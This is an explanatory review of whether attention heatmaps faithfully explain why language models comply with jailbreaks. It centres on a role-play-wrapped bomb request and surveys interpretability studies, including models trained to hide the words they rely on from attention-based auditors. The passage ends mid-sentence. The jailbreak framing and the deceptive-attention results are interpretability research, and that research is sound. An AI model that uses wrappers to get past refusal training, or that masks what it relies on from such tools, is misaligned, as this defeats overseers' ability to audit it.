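# When attention patterns can and cannot explain a model's safety failures

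## What an attention pattern is and what a diagnosis based on one claims

Most of today's language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predict the next one. Attention is the operation that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each time it runs, it assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to every token available to it, and anyone with access to the model's internals can plot those weights as a heatmap. Researchers have long used such heatmaps to explain what a model did, and more recently to explain safety failures, in which a model helps with something its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers outside the companies that build the models need open models for this work, and most of the studies use ones with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest models in use.

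In a typical case, a user asks a model for instructions to make a bomb, and the model refuses. The user then places the same request inside a role-play scene, and the model answers. An analyst draws an attention heatmap for each prompt, sees far less weight on the request in the role-play version, and concludes that the model complied because it did not attend to the harmful part. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) makes this diagnosis of jailbreaks in general, which are attempts to get a model past its training to refuse. It says that attention to the unsafe request gradually shrinks during a jailbreak, "ultimately causing a jailbreak". *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) instead attributes potentially harmful answers to the model's heavy attention to the text around the request. In such cases, "harmful span" refers to the request and "wrapper" to the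 text around it.

The model refuses the bare request because developers fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a narrower set of examples, here harmful requests paired with refusals. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this method's weakness to the model learning to judge a request's apparent intent, so a request that hides its intent can get through. Their employer, OpenAI, trained GPT-5 on the safety of the answer instead. This leaves room for partial help, so "refused or complied" describes newer models more crudely than older ones.

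Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measures over-refusal as the share of benign prompts that a model refuses, and separately measures harmful compliance as the share of harmful prompts that get unsafe content. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to the harmful training examples, which contain plenty of harmless wording that the model also learns to refuse. If that is right, the words that trigger a refusal may not be the ones an analyst marks as harmful, which complicates the interpretation of any heatmap of the marked words.

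### How attention moves information

For every token, the model keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token alone, and each layer adds to it. A layer's attention heads work in parallel, reading from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adding what they gather to the current one. The layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each position's vector without reading any other position. Information can therefore get from the request to the start of the answer only through attention heads, though not necessarily in one step.

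Each head multiplies the vectors by learned matrices to make three shorter vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what the head is looking for from that position, the key encodes what a query can match there, and the value holds what the head will copy if it does. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, gave the formula that models still use. The head computes a score for each pair of positions i and j, then turns the scores into shares:

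sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The dimension of the query and key vectors is d, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a range where training works well. The second line is the softmax, whose sum runs over every position that i can attend to. In today's chat models, these are i itself and all earlier positions. The attention weight that position i gives to position j is aᵢⱼ, and the weights from each position sum to 1. The full table of weights for one head on one input is that head's attention pattern. A heatmap shows this table or an average of many such tables.

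Because the weights are shares, a token can lose weight even when the query, the key and the score behind that weight stay the same. Take three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If we add another token with a score of 2, the top weight drops from 0.67 to 0.40. A wrapper adds tokens, so we should expect the harmful span to lose some weight even if the added text is harmless.

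The weight settles how much the head copies from a token. What it copies is a separate matter, as Elhage and colleagues stress. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the head's output at position i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼWₒ

where vⱼ is the value vector at position j and Wₒ is the learned matrix that writes the result back into the residual stream. Each term of the sum is one token's contribution, and a small weight on a large vector can contribute more than a large weight on a small one.

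After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token, and those scores determine whether the reply opens with an apology or with a list of materials. Ferrando and colleagues show that each score is a sum of one term for each attention head, one for each MLP, and one for the input token at that position. The attention pattern is a factor in the heads' terms, but it doesn't show what the MLPs added.

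### What the heatmap shows and what the analyst infers

A heatmap shows where one head attended on one input. Whether the request "got little attention" depends on which heads are examined, which position the weights are taken from, and how they are combined. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models that Hu and colleagues study, has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, which makes 1,024 attention patterns for every prompt. Hu and colleagues take the weights from the last position of the input, just before the model replies, and add up those that fall on the request. That position is usually part of the formatting that opens the model's turn, not the user's text. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* instead takes the largest weight in each part of the prompt and averages it over many prompts. A long request whose tokens each get a little weight has a high sum and a low maximum,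 so the two papers could describe the same pattern differently.

The labels on the heatmap can mislead as well. A column labeled "bomb" represents the vector at that token's position, and by the middle layers this vector also contains information that earlier heads copied from other tokens. Any token after the request can also attend back to it, so by then the part of the wrapper that follows may contain information about the bomb. A head that attends only to the wrapper's last word may therefore be getting information about the request indirectly.

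An analyst who says that the model "did not look at" the request starts from a fact about one step of copying, infers that the model lacked information about the request, and then infers that this is why it complied. The everyday meaning of "attention" makes both inferences easy to miss. A transformer can still have information about the request when the attention weight on it is low in one head, or even in most heads, whereas a driver who never looked at a road sign could not have obeyed it.

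In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so they would make better decisions even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked. We therefore can't establish that a heatmap is faithful by asking people whether it makes sense or by finding that it helps them.

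The bomb diagnosis is highly plausible because it points to a visible change where a reader expects the trouble to be, and because it fits a familiar picture of human error. Neither reason bears on whether the diagnosis is faithful. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and later work often treated it as interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim of built-in interpretability needs testing like any other, and that a heatmap is a claim about which parts of the input mattered.

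Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg would also stop requiring a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness, since a method might be faithful enough for one task, or for one neighbourhood of similar inputs, and fail elsewhere. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) add in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention scores can offer one explanation of an output without offering the only one. This seems a fair standard for safety failures too. Lost attention could contribute to one jailbreak and play little role in the next, so a general diagnosis has to be tested across the range of cases it is meant to cover.

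### Four claims inside one diagnosis

"The model complied because it did not attend to the request" contains several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

| Claim | In the bomb example | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern changed | The request gets less weight inside the role-play scene than on its own | Measuring the weights in both prompts |
| The change predicts compliance | The less weight a wrapped request gets, the more often the model answers it | Comparing wrapped requests that the model answered with ones it refused |
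| The change caused compliance | The model answered because the weight fell, and not because of something else the scene did | Lowering the weight on the request without changing the text |
| Restoring the pattern would prevent compliance | With the weight back on the request, the model refuses | Raising the weight in the wrapped prompt, and checking harmless prompts as well |

Two heatmaps side by side can show only that the attention pattern changed. Testing whether the change predicts a jailbreak's success requires many requests wrapped in jailbreak text, including some the model refused. If the weight on the harmful span fell just as far in the refused requests as in the successful ones, the drop does not predict success. Comparing wrapped requests with bare ones cannot test this, because the extra text lowers the weight whether or not the jailbreak works.

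Attention weight may predict compliance without causing it, because the wrapper alters much more than attention. Suppose the role-play scene shifts the model's internal representation of the request towards fiction, and this shift separately lowers the weight on the request and weakens the tendency to refuse. Weight and compliance would then move together although neither affected the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to show which claims different kinds of evidence support. When internal values correlate with refusal, a researcher may say that refusal can be read off from them, but not that they produce it. When overwriting the values changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may report that effect for the conditions tested, but may not call the values the mechanism of refusal or assume that the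 effect extends to new jailbreaks. A claim about a single past case, such as that this jailbreak would have failed if the values had been different, is even harder to support. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) also warns that a description can be consistent with a model and still pick out a correlate of the behaviour. The bomb diagnosis makes a claim about a single past case, supported only by a correlation.

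Evidence about causes has to come from changing the attention while keeping the text the same, for instance by blocking or replacing what the heads read as the model runs. The claim that losing the attention pattern caused the failure is separate from the claim that restoring it would bring back refusal, and either can be true without the other. A wrapper may defeat refusal in two ways at once, so that undoing one leaves the other in effect. A repair may also succeed for reasons unrelated to the original fault, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

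The softmax makes this second possibility serious. Attention weights sum to 1, so any weight returned to the request must come from other tokens, and the "restored" pattern is one that neither the bare prompt nor the wrapped prompt produced. Forcing a model into that pattern might bring back the refusal simply by making alarming words count for more in every text. The model might then also refuse a history student who asks how investigators identified the bomb used in a famous attack, and the change would still look like a success in a test that used only harmful prompts.

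## Tests of whether attention weights explain a model's output

The debate over attention as an explanation began in 2019 with text classifiers much smaller and simpler than today's chat models. Most used a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and passes information from each word to the next. Usually one network read forwards and another backwards, so the vector at each word, called its hidden state, could contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer gave each hidden state a weight and computed the weighted average, which a final layer turned into a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Each text therefore had one set of weights, which researchers often displayed as a heatmap over the words.

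### Different weights, same output

If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing them should change the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both expectations on film reviews, news articles, tweets, hospital notes, and some question-answering and reasoning tasks.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and the leave-one-out score measures how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. Agreement between the rankings was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. In the recurrent classifiers, the average τ between attention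 weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and label. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

A low τ is evidence against attention only if the gradient and leave-one-out scores it is compared with are correct, and Jain and Wallace did not claim that those scores were the ground truth. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that explanation methods in general tend to disagree with one another. Long texts also contain many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary ranking lowers τ. Jain and Wallace answered that this noise should have lowered τ equally in every comparison, whereas gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much better than either did with attention on nearly all the datasets.

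Jain and Wallace found less support for the second expectation. They kept the hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text, and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often tiny, even when one word had held a large share of the weight. In one negative film review, the model gave a high weight to "waste", which looks like a sensible reason to classify the review as negative, yet shuffling the weights typically moved the output by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

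They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the output nearly unchanged, with a shift of at most 0.01 for classification. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the divergence came close to that maximum. For the film review, the search produced a heatmap that highlighted "was" instead of "waste", while the model gave the same confident negative verdict.

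In one exception, changing the attention weights did change the prediction when the model had judged from a hospital note that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such notes are decisive, so a model that misses them has little other evidence to use.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They asked only whether attention weights ranked the hidden states by their importance to the model's decision, and ignored how those states were computed. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Their models classified questions by topic and predicted the star ratings of reviews.

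Removing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which is evidence that the weights reflect importance. But in recurrent models that attended over sentences, removing it changed the label in only about 9 to 14% of texts, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer. The weights may still rank the sentences correctly. If a question mentions sport in several sentences, for example, removing the most important one may not change the label.

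Serrano and Smith removed hidden states in descending order of attention weight until the model's label changed, then compared the number removed with the number other orderings required. If the weights ranked importance well, no other ordering should have changed the label with far fewer removals, but ordering by gradient often did. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ordering needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Models that attended over hundreds of words often kept their original label until a large share of the words had been removed.

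Decisions changed sooner in models whose hidden states mixed in information from only a few neighbouring words. In models with no mixing, the weights ranked importance about as well as the gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace had found the same contrast in their correlations. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from treating a hidden state as if it represented one word when it also contains information about many others.

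### The case for the defence

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected to the shuffling and the search. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them. That part had been trained together with the rest of the network, so substituting other weights creates a model that nobody has trained. The search also had a lot of freedom because it could choose new weights for each review separately. The average review in one of the datasets has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single number.

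*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this objection in its definition of faithfulness. An explanation must predict the effects of interventions, but only those that the model's training prepared it for. Shuffled weights would fail that condition, and so would many of the edits researchers make to attention in chat models. Anyone who dismisses Jain and Wallace on this ground therefore has to apply the same standard to experiments that favour attention.

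Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. First, they trained models that gave every word equal attention weight. On two news datasets this made little difference. F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They argued that if a task doesn't need attention, being able to shuffle the weights without harm isn't evidence about attention in general, so they dropped both datasets. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, which showed that attention helped somewhat.

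They next trained the same model from eight different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights stayed similar from run to run on single sentences from film reviews. They varied widely on hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis, so it is less surprising that a search could find very different weights for those notes.

The third test moved the weights into a simpler model, which processes each word without seeing its neighbours. Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed the simple model's weights in advance and trained the rest of it. If the recurrent model's weights were arbitrary, they should be no help. The F1 scores show that they did help:

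| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anemia notes | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Copied from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copied from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test, which repaired the flaw that Wiegreffe and Pinter saw in the original search. They trained a complete second model to make the same predictions as the first with different attention. For each text, the training minimised

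TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the original model. The first term is the distance between their predictions ŷ, and the second rewards distance between their attention weights α, with λ setting the balance. One set of parameters now had to work for every text. Such adversaries exist: on all four datasets, one matched the original's F1 while its weights differed by an average of at least 0.4 on the scale that ends at 0.69. Going further was cheap on the review sentences, but on the diabetes notes the most extreme adversaries fell to an F1 of about 0.64. The original search had therefore exaggerated how freely the weights can vary, though it was right that they can vary. As the table shows, the adversary's weights were also poor guides for the simple model on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter put the exception, anemia, down to that dataset's lopsided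 labels and to an adversary that had strayed less far from the original.

These results are evidence that attention weights aren't arbitrary, but they don't establish that the weights explain the original model's output. Weights that help a second model must identify words that are informative about the task. The original model might attend to those words and still compute its answer in some other way.

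Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one explanation among several, so a second heatmap that fits the prediction doesn't make the first one false. This holds if an explanation only needs to be plausible. They concede that anyone who wants the one true, faithful explanation should be troubled by the alternatives, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side. A safety diagnosis usually needs a faithful explanation. Saying that a model complied *because* it gave the request little weight implies that more weight would have mattered. Very different attention patterns can give the same output, which is a reason to doubt that.

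### Training a model to hide what it uses

Nobody can object to detached weights in the experiments of Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, because they trained the models that produced the misleading patterns. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

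penalty = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention on the forbidden words. The penalty is zero when m is 0 and grows without limit as m approaches 1. Nothing in the objective discouraged the model from using the words.

In one task, pronouns alone determined the correct label. An ordinary recurrent classifier put 96.8% of its attention on them and got every test case right. When Pruthi and colleagues hid the pronouns' gender, accuracy reached at most 63.3%. When training penalized attention to the pronouns, their share of attention fell below a millionth of a percent, but the classifier still got every case right, so it must have been using the pronouns despite giving them almost no attention.

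BERT, an early transformer, could do the same. Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between the forbidden words and the rest of the text at every layer, so that information about the pronouns could not pass through neighbouring words. They also penalised the highest attention to those words in any head, in case an auditor checked the heads one by one. This maximum fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%, while the model's accuracy was 99.9%. The method sometimes failed. In one task, the models had to judge a film review with an unrelated sentence attached. When the whole review was forbidden, the recurrent model's accuracy dropped from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT's stayed near 91%.

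The simpler models got around the penalty in two ways. A recurrent network can copy a pronoun's information into neighbouring hidden states before the attention layer runs. When the researchers set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero in the trained model, it still classified over 99% of cases correctly. A model without recurrence, which cannot copy information this way, enlarged the vectors for the forbidden words during training, which made up for their tiny weights. Setting the pronoun weights to zero reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

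The manipulated attention patterns also misled people. Three graduate students looked at 50 ordinary and 50 manipulated heatmaps from classifiers that relied partly on gender to distinguish physicians from surgeons. They judged that gender had influenced the prediction for 66% of the ordinary heatmaps and none of the manipulated ones. On a scale from 1 to 4 for how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, the ordinary heatmaps scored 3.00 and the manipulated ones 2.67. The panel was very small, though its members agreed almost perfectly.

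The models in this study gave little attention weight to words they used because their training penalized attention to those words. Developers have no obvious reason to train a chat model with such a penalty, so the study doesn't measure how often low attention is misleading in practice. But many safety diagnoses start by inferring that a model did not use a request because the request got almost no attention weight, and the study shows that this inference is not valid in general.

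### Why shuffling made so little difference

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, offered an explanation for the original results and a partial remedy. In these classifiers the score for a label is a weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would give by itself:

score = Σₜ αₜ (W hₜ + b)

where αₜ is the weight on word t, hₜ is its hidden state, and W and b belong to the final layer. If all the hidden states would give nearly the same score, any set of weights yields nearly the same average. Tutek and Šnajder plotted the individual predictions for a film review and found this pattern, with most words, including neutral ones, predicting almost exactly what the whole text did. The recurrent network had already spread the verdict across the text before the attention layer chose where to read.

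Training on labels alone does not require a network to keep each hidden state close to its own word. Tutek and Šnajder encouraged this closeness either by penalising the distance between a hidden state and its word's input vector or by also training the network to fill in masked words. With the distance penalty, shuffling lowered F1 by 43.3 points instead of 13.4 on full film reviews, and by 18.0 instead of 5.0 on review sentences. Performance without shuffling fell by about a point. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) got a similar result by making the hidden states differ more from one another.

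If shuffling a model's attention weights changes its output, the output depends on those weights, which is necessary for them to explain it. A reader of the heatmap could still misjudge how the output depends on them. Tutek and Šnajder call their remedy "by no means foolproof", and it requires retraining, so it can't validate a heatmap from a model already trained in the usual way.

### Attention has no sign

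Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a word that supports the output from one that works against it. A reader can therefore mistake the direction of a word's effect even when the word does matter. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They removed the word or image region with the highest weight and checked the model's confidence in its original answer. If the confidence rose, the removed word or region had been working against that answer.

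In recurrent and convolutional models with an attention layer, the word or region with the highest weight did not support the model's answer for 31% of inputs, compared with 43% for one picked at random. In transformers the figures were 45% and 47%, so the highest weight was barely better than chance. Combining the weights with gradients, which can be positive or negative, reduced the rate to 7% in the recurrent and convolutional models and 21% in the transformers. The transformers were two models that answer questions about images, and Liu and colleagues used only the last attention layer, so the exact figure may not hold for chat models. Attention may still be a guide to importance, since raw weights did reasonably well on some older measures that ignore whether an input supports or opposes the answer.

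An explanation of a refusal has to show whether attention to a word pushes the model towards refusing or towards complying. High attention on the word "bomb" could do either, because a model also has to read a request in order to carry it out. An analyst who sees that attention will probably assume that it pushes the model towards refusing.

### From classifiers to chat models

Some of these findings don't transfer directly to transformer chat models. The classifiers could still work with scrambled attention weights because a recurrent network passes information between words even without attention. A transformer passes information between words only through attention, so a chat model can't be expected to work with all its attention patterns scrambled. The label-change test is also hard to transfer. Serrano and Smith warn that when a model chooses its next word from a whole vocabulary, almost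 anything might change its choice. But the choice of whether to refuse is closer to the two-way decisions of the old classifiers.

The problem of mixed information does carry over to transformers, and it probably gets worse with every layer of attention. Tutek and Šnajder saw a hint of this in a preliminary experiment with deeper recurrent networks. On film reviews, shuffling lowered the F1 score of an ordinary one-layer model by 13.4 points, but that of a three-layer model by only 1.4. Liu and colleagues likewise found more errors of direction in models with more layers. Transformers also have many attention patterns to examine instead of one. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), earlier studies that removed heads from transformers found that the heads with the highest weights were often not the most important.

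Evidence from language models that write text is more recent. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted while a model was working, on 36 matched cases. Only one kind affected the model's behaviour. The kind that drew the most attention had no effect, nor did another that drew nearly as much attention as the effective one. The attention measurements came from one layer, averaged over its heads, so a difference in a single head could have gone unnoticed.

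Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model retain earlier context because they attract attention. In GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models, they added a constant to the attention score of every such token before the softmax, in all layers and heads. At the largest constant, 2.0, average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24%.

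The effects were mostly null. GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. The 3-billion-parameter Llama got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two random seeds. By contrast, inserting new commas at likely clause boundaries damaged later predictions less than inserting random words did, and the benefit was clearest in GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help through the information in their vectors, and that average attention describes the computation but does not cause it. The comparison with random words is imperfect because those words were also inserted at random positions.

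They also cite a memory test in which the models had to pick the right made-up name from four, but they seem to have misinterpreted part of the result. When the fact lay 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B scored 84.0% and the smaller Llama scored 58.5%. We would expect this gap if attention mattered, because by their own measurements OPT-1.3B's attention falls off more slowly with distance, yet they present it as the opposite of what attention would predict. The better evidence for their view is that both models improved as the fact moved further away, even though attention to distant tokens declined. Even this is uncertain, because the spacing between the competing facts also changed.

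The intervention was also mild. Adding 2.0 to a token's attention score multiplies its term in the softmax by about 7.4, but these tokens are so common that their increases presumably partly offset one another, and their average attention rose by less than a quarter. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise only for tokens five positions back, not at the longer distances where many of the null results lie. The paper also reports outcomes as points of improvement or harm without clearly defining the underlying score.

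The models had at most 3.2 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, and articles and commas are very different from a harmful request. The result is a reason not to assume that more attention to a token will change what a model does. It does not show whether a larger shift, confined to a few heads that attend to the request, could change a refusal, since the same shift applied to every head might help in some and do harm in others.

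## From attention weights to influence: rollout, flow and attribution

A token's attention weight is only one of several factors that determine its influence on the output. An attribution method is meant to account for the others as well, and scores each input token's influence on a chosen output. Several such methods build on attention weights, and each fixes some defects of the raw weights but not others.

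### Competition for weight, and what a head copies

The softmax makes the attention weights at each position sum to 1, so each token's weight depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose that, for one head at the last position, the exponentiated scores sum to 6 over a harmful span and 4 over the rest of the prompt. The span then gets 6/10, or 0.6, of the attention. If a wrapper adds tokens whose exponentiated scores sum to 10, the span's share falls to 6/20, or 0.3, and the wrapper gets 0.5, even though the span's scores haven't changed.

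In a real prompt, the wrapper would usually change some scores too. An analyst can separate this effect from dilution by comparing the span's weight with the weights of other tokens that appear in both prompts. Dilution alone leaves the ratio at 6 to 4, so a different ratio means that the scores have also changed.

The head also copies different amounts from different tokens. Suppose the vectors it copies have length 4 for the span and length 1 for the wrapper, and the vectors within each group point the same way. The span then contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and the wrapper 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The span adds more than twice as much to the residual stream as the wrapper, even though it has less of the attention weight.

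Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each token's contribution, often called the contribution norm:

contribution norm = ‖aᵢⱼ vⱼWₒ‖

They applied it to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The weights alone suggested that BERT relied heavily on punctuation and two special tokens, one at the start of the input and one that separates passages. But the contribution norms of all these tokens were generally small. For the separator, the attention weight and the length of the copied vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so high weights tended to be offset by short vectors.

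An attention sink is a token that draws a lot of weight but contributes little. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head, so the weight goes to a token where it has little effect. Kevin Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT uses the separator in this way, and the short vectors support that reading. In today's chat models, the sink is often the first token of the input. A low average weight on a request may therefore come largely from heads that attend mostly to the sink, and it tells us little about the few heads that do attend to the request.

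Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT copies shorter vectors from common words than from rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, while rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated. If chat models do the same, raw weights would understate the influence of a rare word, such as the name of an explosive, compared with the common words around it.

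However, a contribution norm measures only a vector's length. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and later layers may ignore a long vector's direction. The norm also can't show whether a token supports or opposes an output. Liu and colleagues tested two models that answer questions about images and found that weights multiplied by vector length got the direction of influence wrong in about 40% of cases, much like raw weights.

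### Tracing attention back to the input: rollout and flow

Weights and contribution norms both describe copying between positions in one layer, but after a few layers the vector at a position no longer represents a single word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect in a six-layer transformer that they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model has to rely on "key", not "cabinets". They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The average rank correlation between the attention weights and these changes was 0.69 in the first layer and about −0.1 in the third and fourth layers.

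Their remedy was to trace the attention back through all the layers to the input. Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer to get one matrix of weights, W. It mixes this with the identity matrix I, which stands for the part of each vector that stays where it is in the residual stream, and then multiplies the layers together:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

R = A_L ⋯ A₂A₁

Here L is the number of layers, and the entry of R in row i and column j is the share of position i's final vector that rollout attributes to input token j. The matrix product computes this share by multiplying the weights along each path from i back to j and adding up the results.

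Rollout can be calculated by hand for a model with two tokens and two layers. The first token can attend only to itself. In both layers, the second token gives the first a weight of 0.8 and itself a weight of 0.2. Rollout assigns half the flow to the residual stream, which changes these weights to 0.4 and 0.6. Information from the first token can reach the second token's final vector by moving to the second position in the first layer and staying there in the second (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24), or by staying at the first position in the first layer and moving in the second (1 × 0.4 = 0.4). Rollout adds the weights of these two paths, which gives the first token a score of 0.64 and leaves the second with 0.36.

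Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could pass from each input token to the final vector. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, which is 0.4 on both paths from the first token. These paths share no pipe, so the token's maximum flow is 0.8. The second token has a single path with a capacity of 0.6 at each step, so its maximum flow is 0.6. The two scores sum to 1.4 because each is a maximum calculated separately, so they are not shares of a total.

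For the final layer of the verb model, the correlation with the effects of replacing words rose from 0.29 for raw weights to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, although the raw weights of the first layer had already reached 0.69. Both methods did much worse on a version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Abnar and Zuidema compared them with gradients on 100 texts and found correlations of 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for raw weights.

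Both methods depend on the assumption that half of each vector stays in place. If nine-tenths stayed in the two-token model, rollout would give the first token 0.15 instead of 0.64. Both methods also ignore the length and direction of what the heads copy. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of propagation through attention, which need not match how the model's vectors change.

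In chat models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases both methods towards the start of the input unless the analyst corrects for how many tokens each position can attend to. In the two-token model, each layer multiplies the second token's share of its own final vector by 0.6, so after 32 layers rollout would attribute less than one ten-millionth of that vector to the second token and the rest to the first. If a jailbreak prompt opens with the wrapper, uncorrected rollout could make the wrapper look dominant merely because it comes first.

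Flow is also slow to compute. In the worst case, its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a prompt ten times as long could take 10,000 times as long to analyse.

Rollout and flow give the same heatmap whichever output the analyst wants to explain, so they can't separate evidence for refusing from evidence for complying. In one correctly classified sentence from Abnar and Zuidema, both methods gave relatively high scores to the subject "article" and to the misleading plural "systems". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges this limit but defends rollout as the most direct readout of how a transformer routes information. That supports using rollout to study routing, but explaining a refusal requires a method specific to that output.

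### Gradient-weighted attention

Gradients can tie an attention pattern to one output. The analyst chooses the output, such as the model's score for a first word that opens a refusal, and calculates how much that score would change if each attention weight rose slightly. From the formula for a head's output, this gradient is

∂y/∂aᵢⱼ = gᵢ · (vⱼWₒ)

where y is the chosen score and gᵢ is the gradient of y with respect to the head's output at position i. Multiplying it by the weight gives aᵢⱼ gᵢ · (vⱼWₒ), which is the token's contribution measured along the direction that raises the chosen score. Let gᵢ have length 1 in the earlier example. If the span's contribution of length 1.2 is at right angles to gᵢ, it scores zero. The wrapper's contribution, of length 0.5, could score anything from −0.5 to 0.5.

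Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined gradients with the rollout idea. For the chosen output, their method works out the gradient for every attention weight and also a relevance score, which it obtains by passing the output's score backwards through the network. It multiplies the two, sets negative results to zero, and averages over the heads. Then it adds the identity matrix and multiplies the layers together, as rollout does:

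Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

Here R is the matrix of relevance scores, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign means that only positive values remain. Unlike rollout, the method can give different heatmaps for different outputs. In later work, the same researchers dropped the relevance scores and multiplied the gradients by the attention weights.

In their test for errors of direction, Liu and colleagues also tried the sign and the size of the gradient separately:

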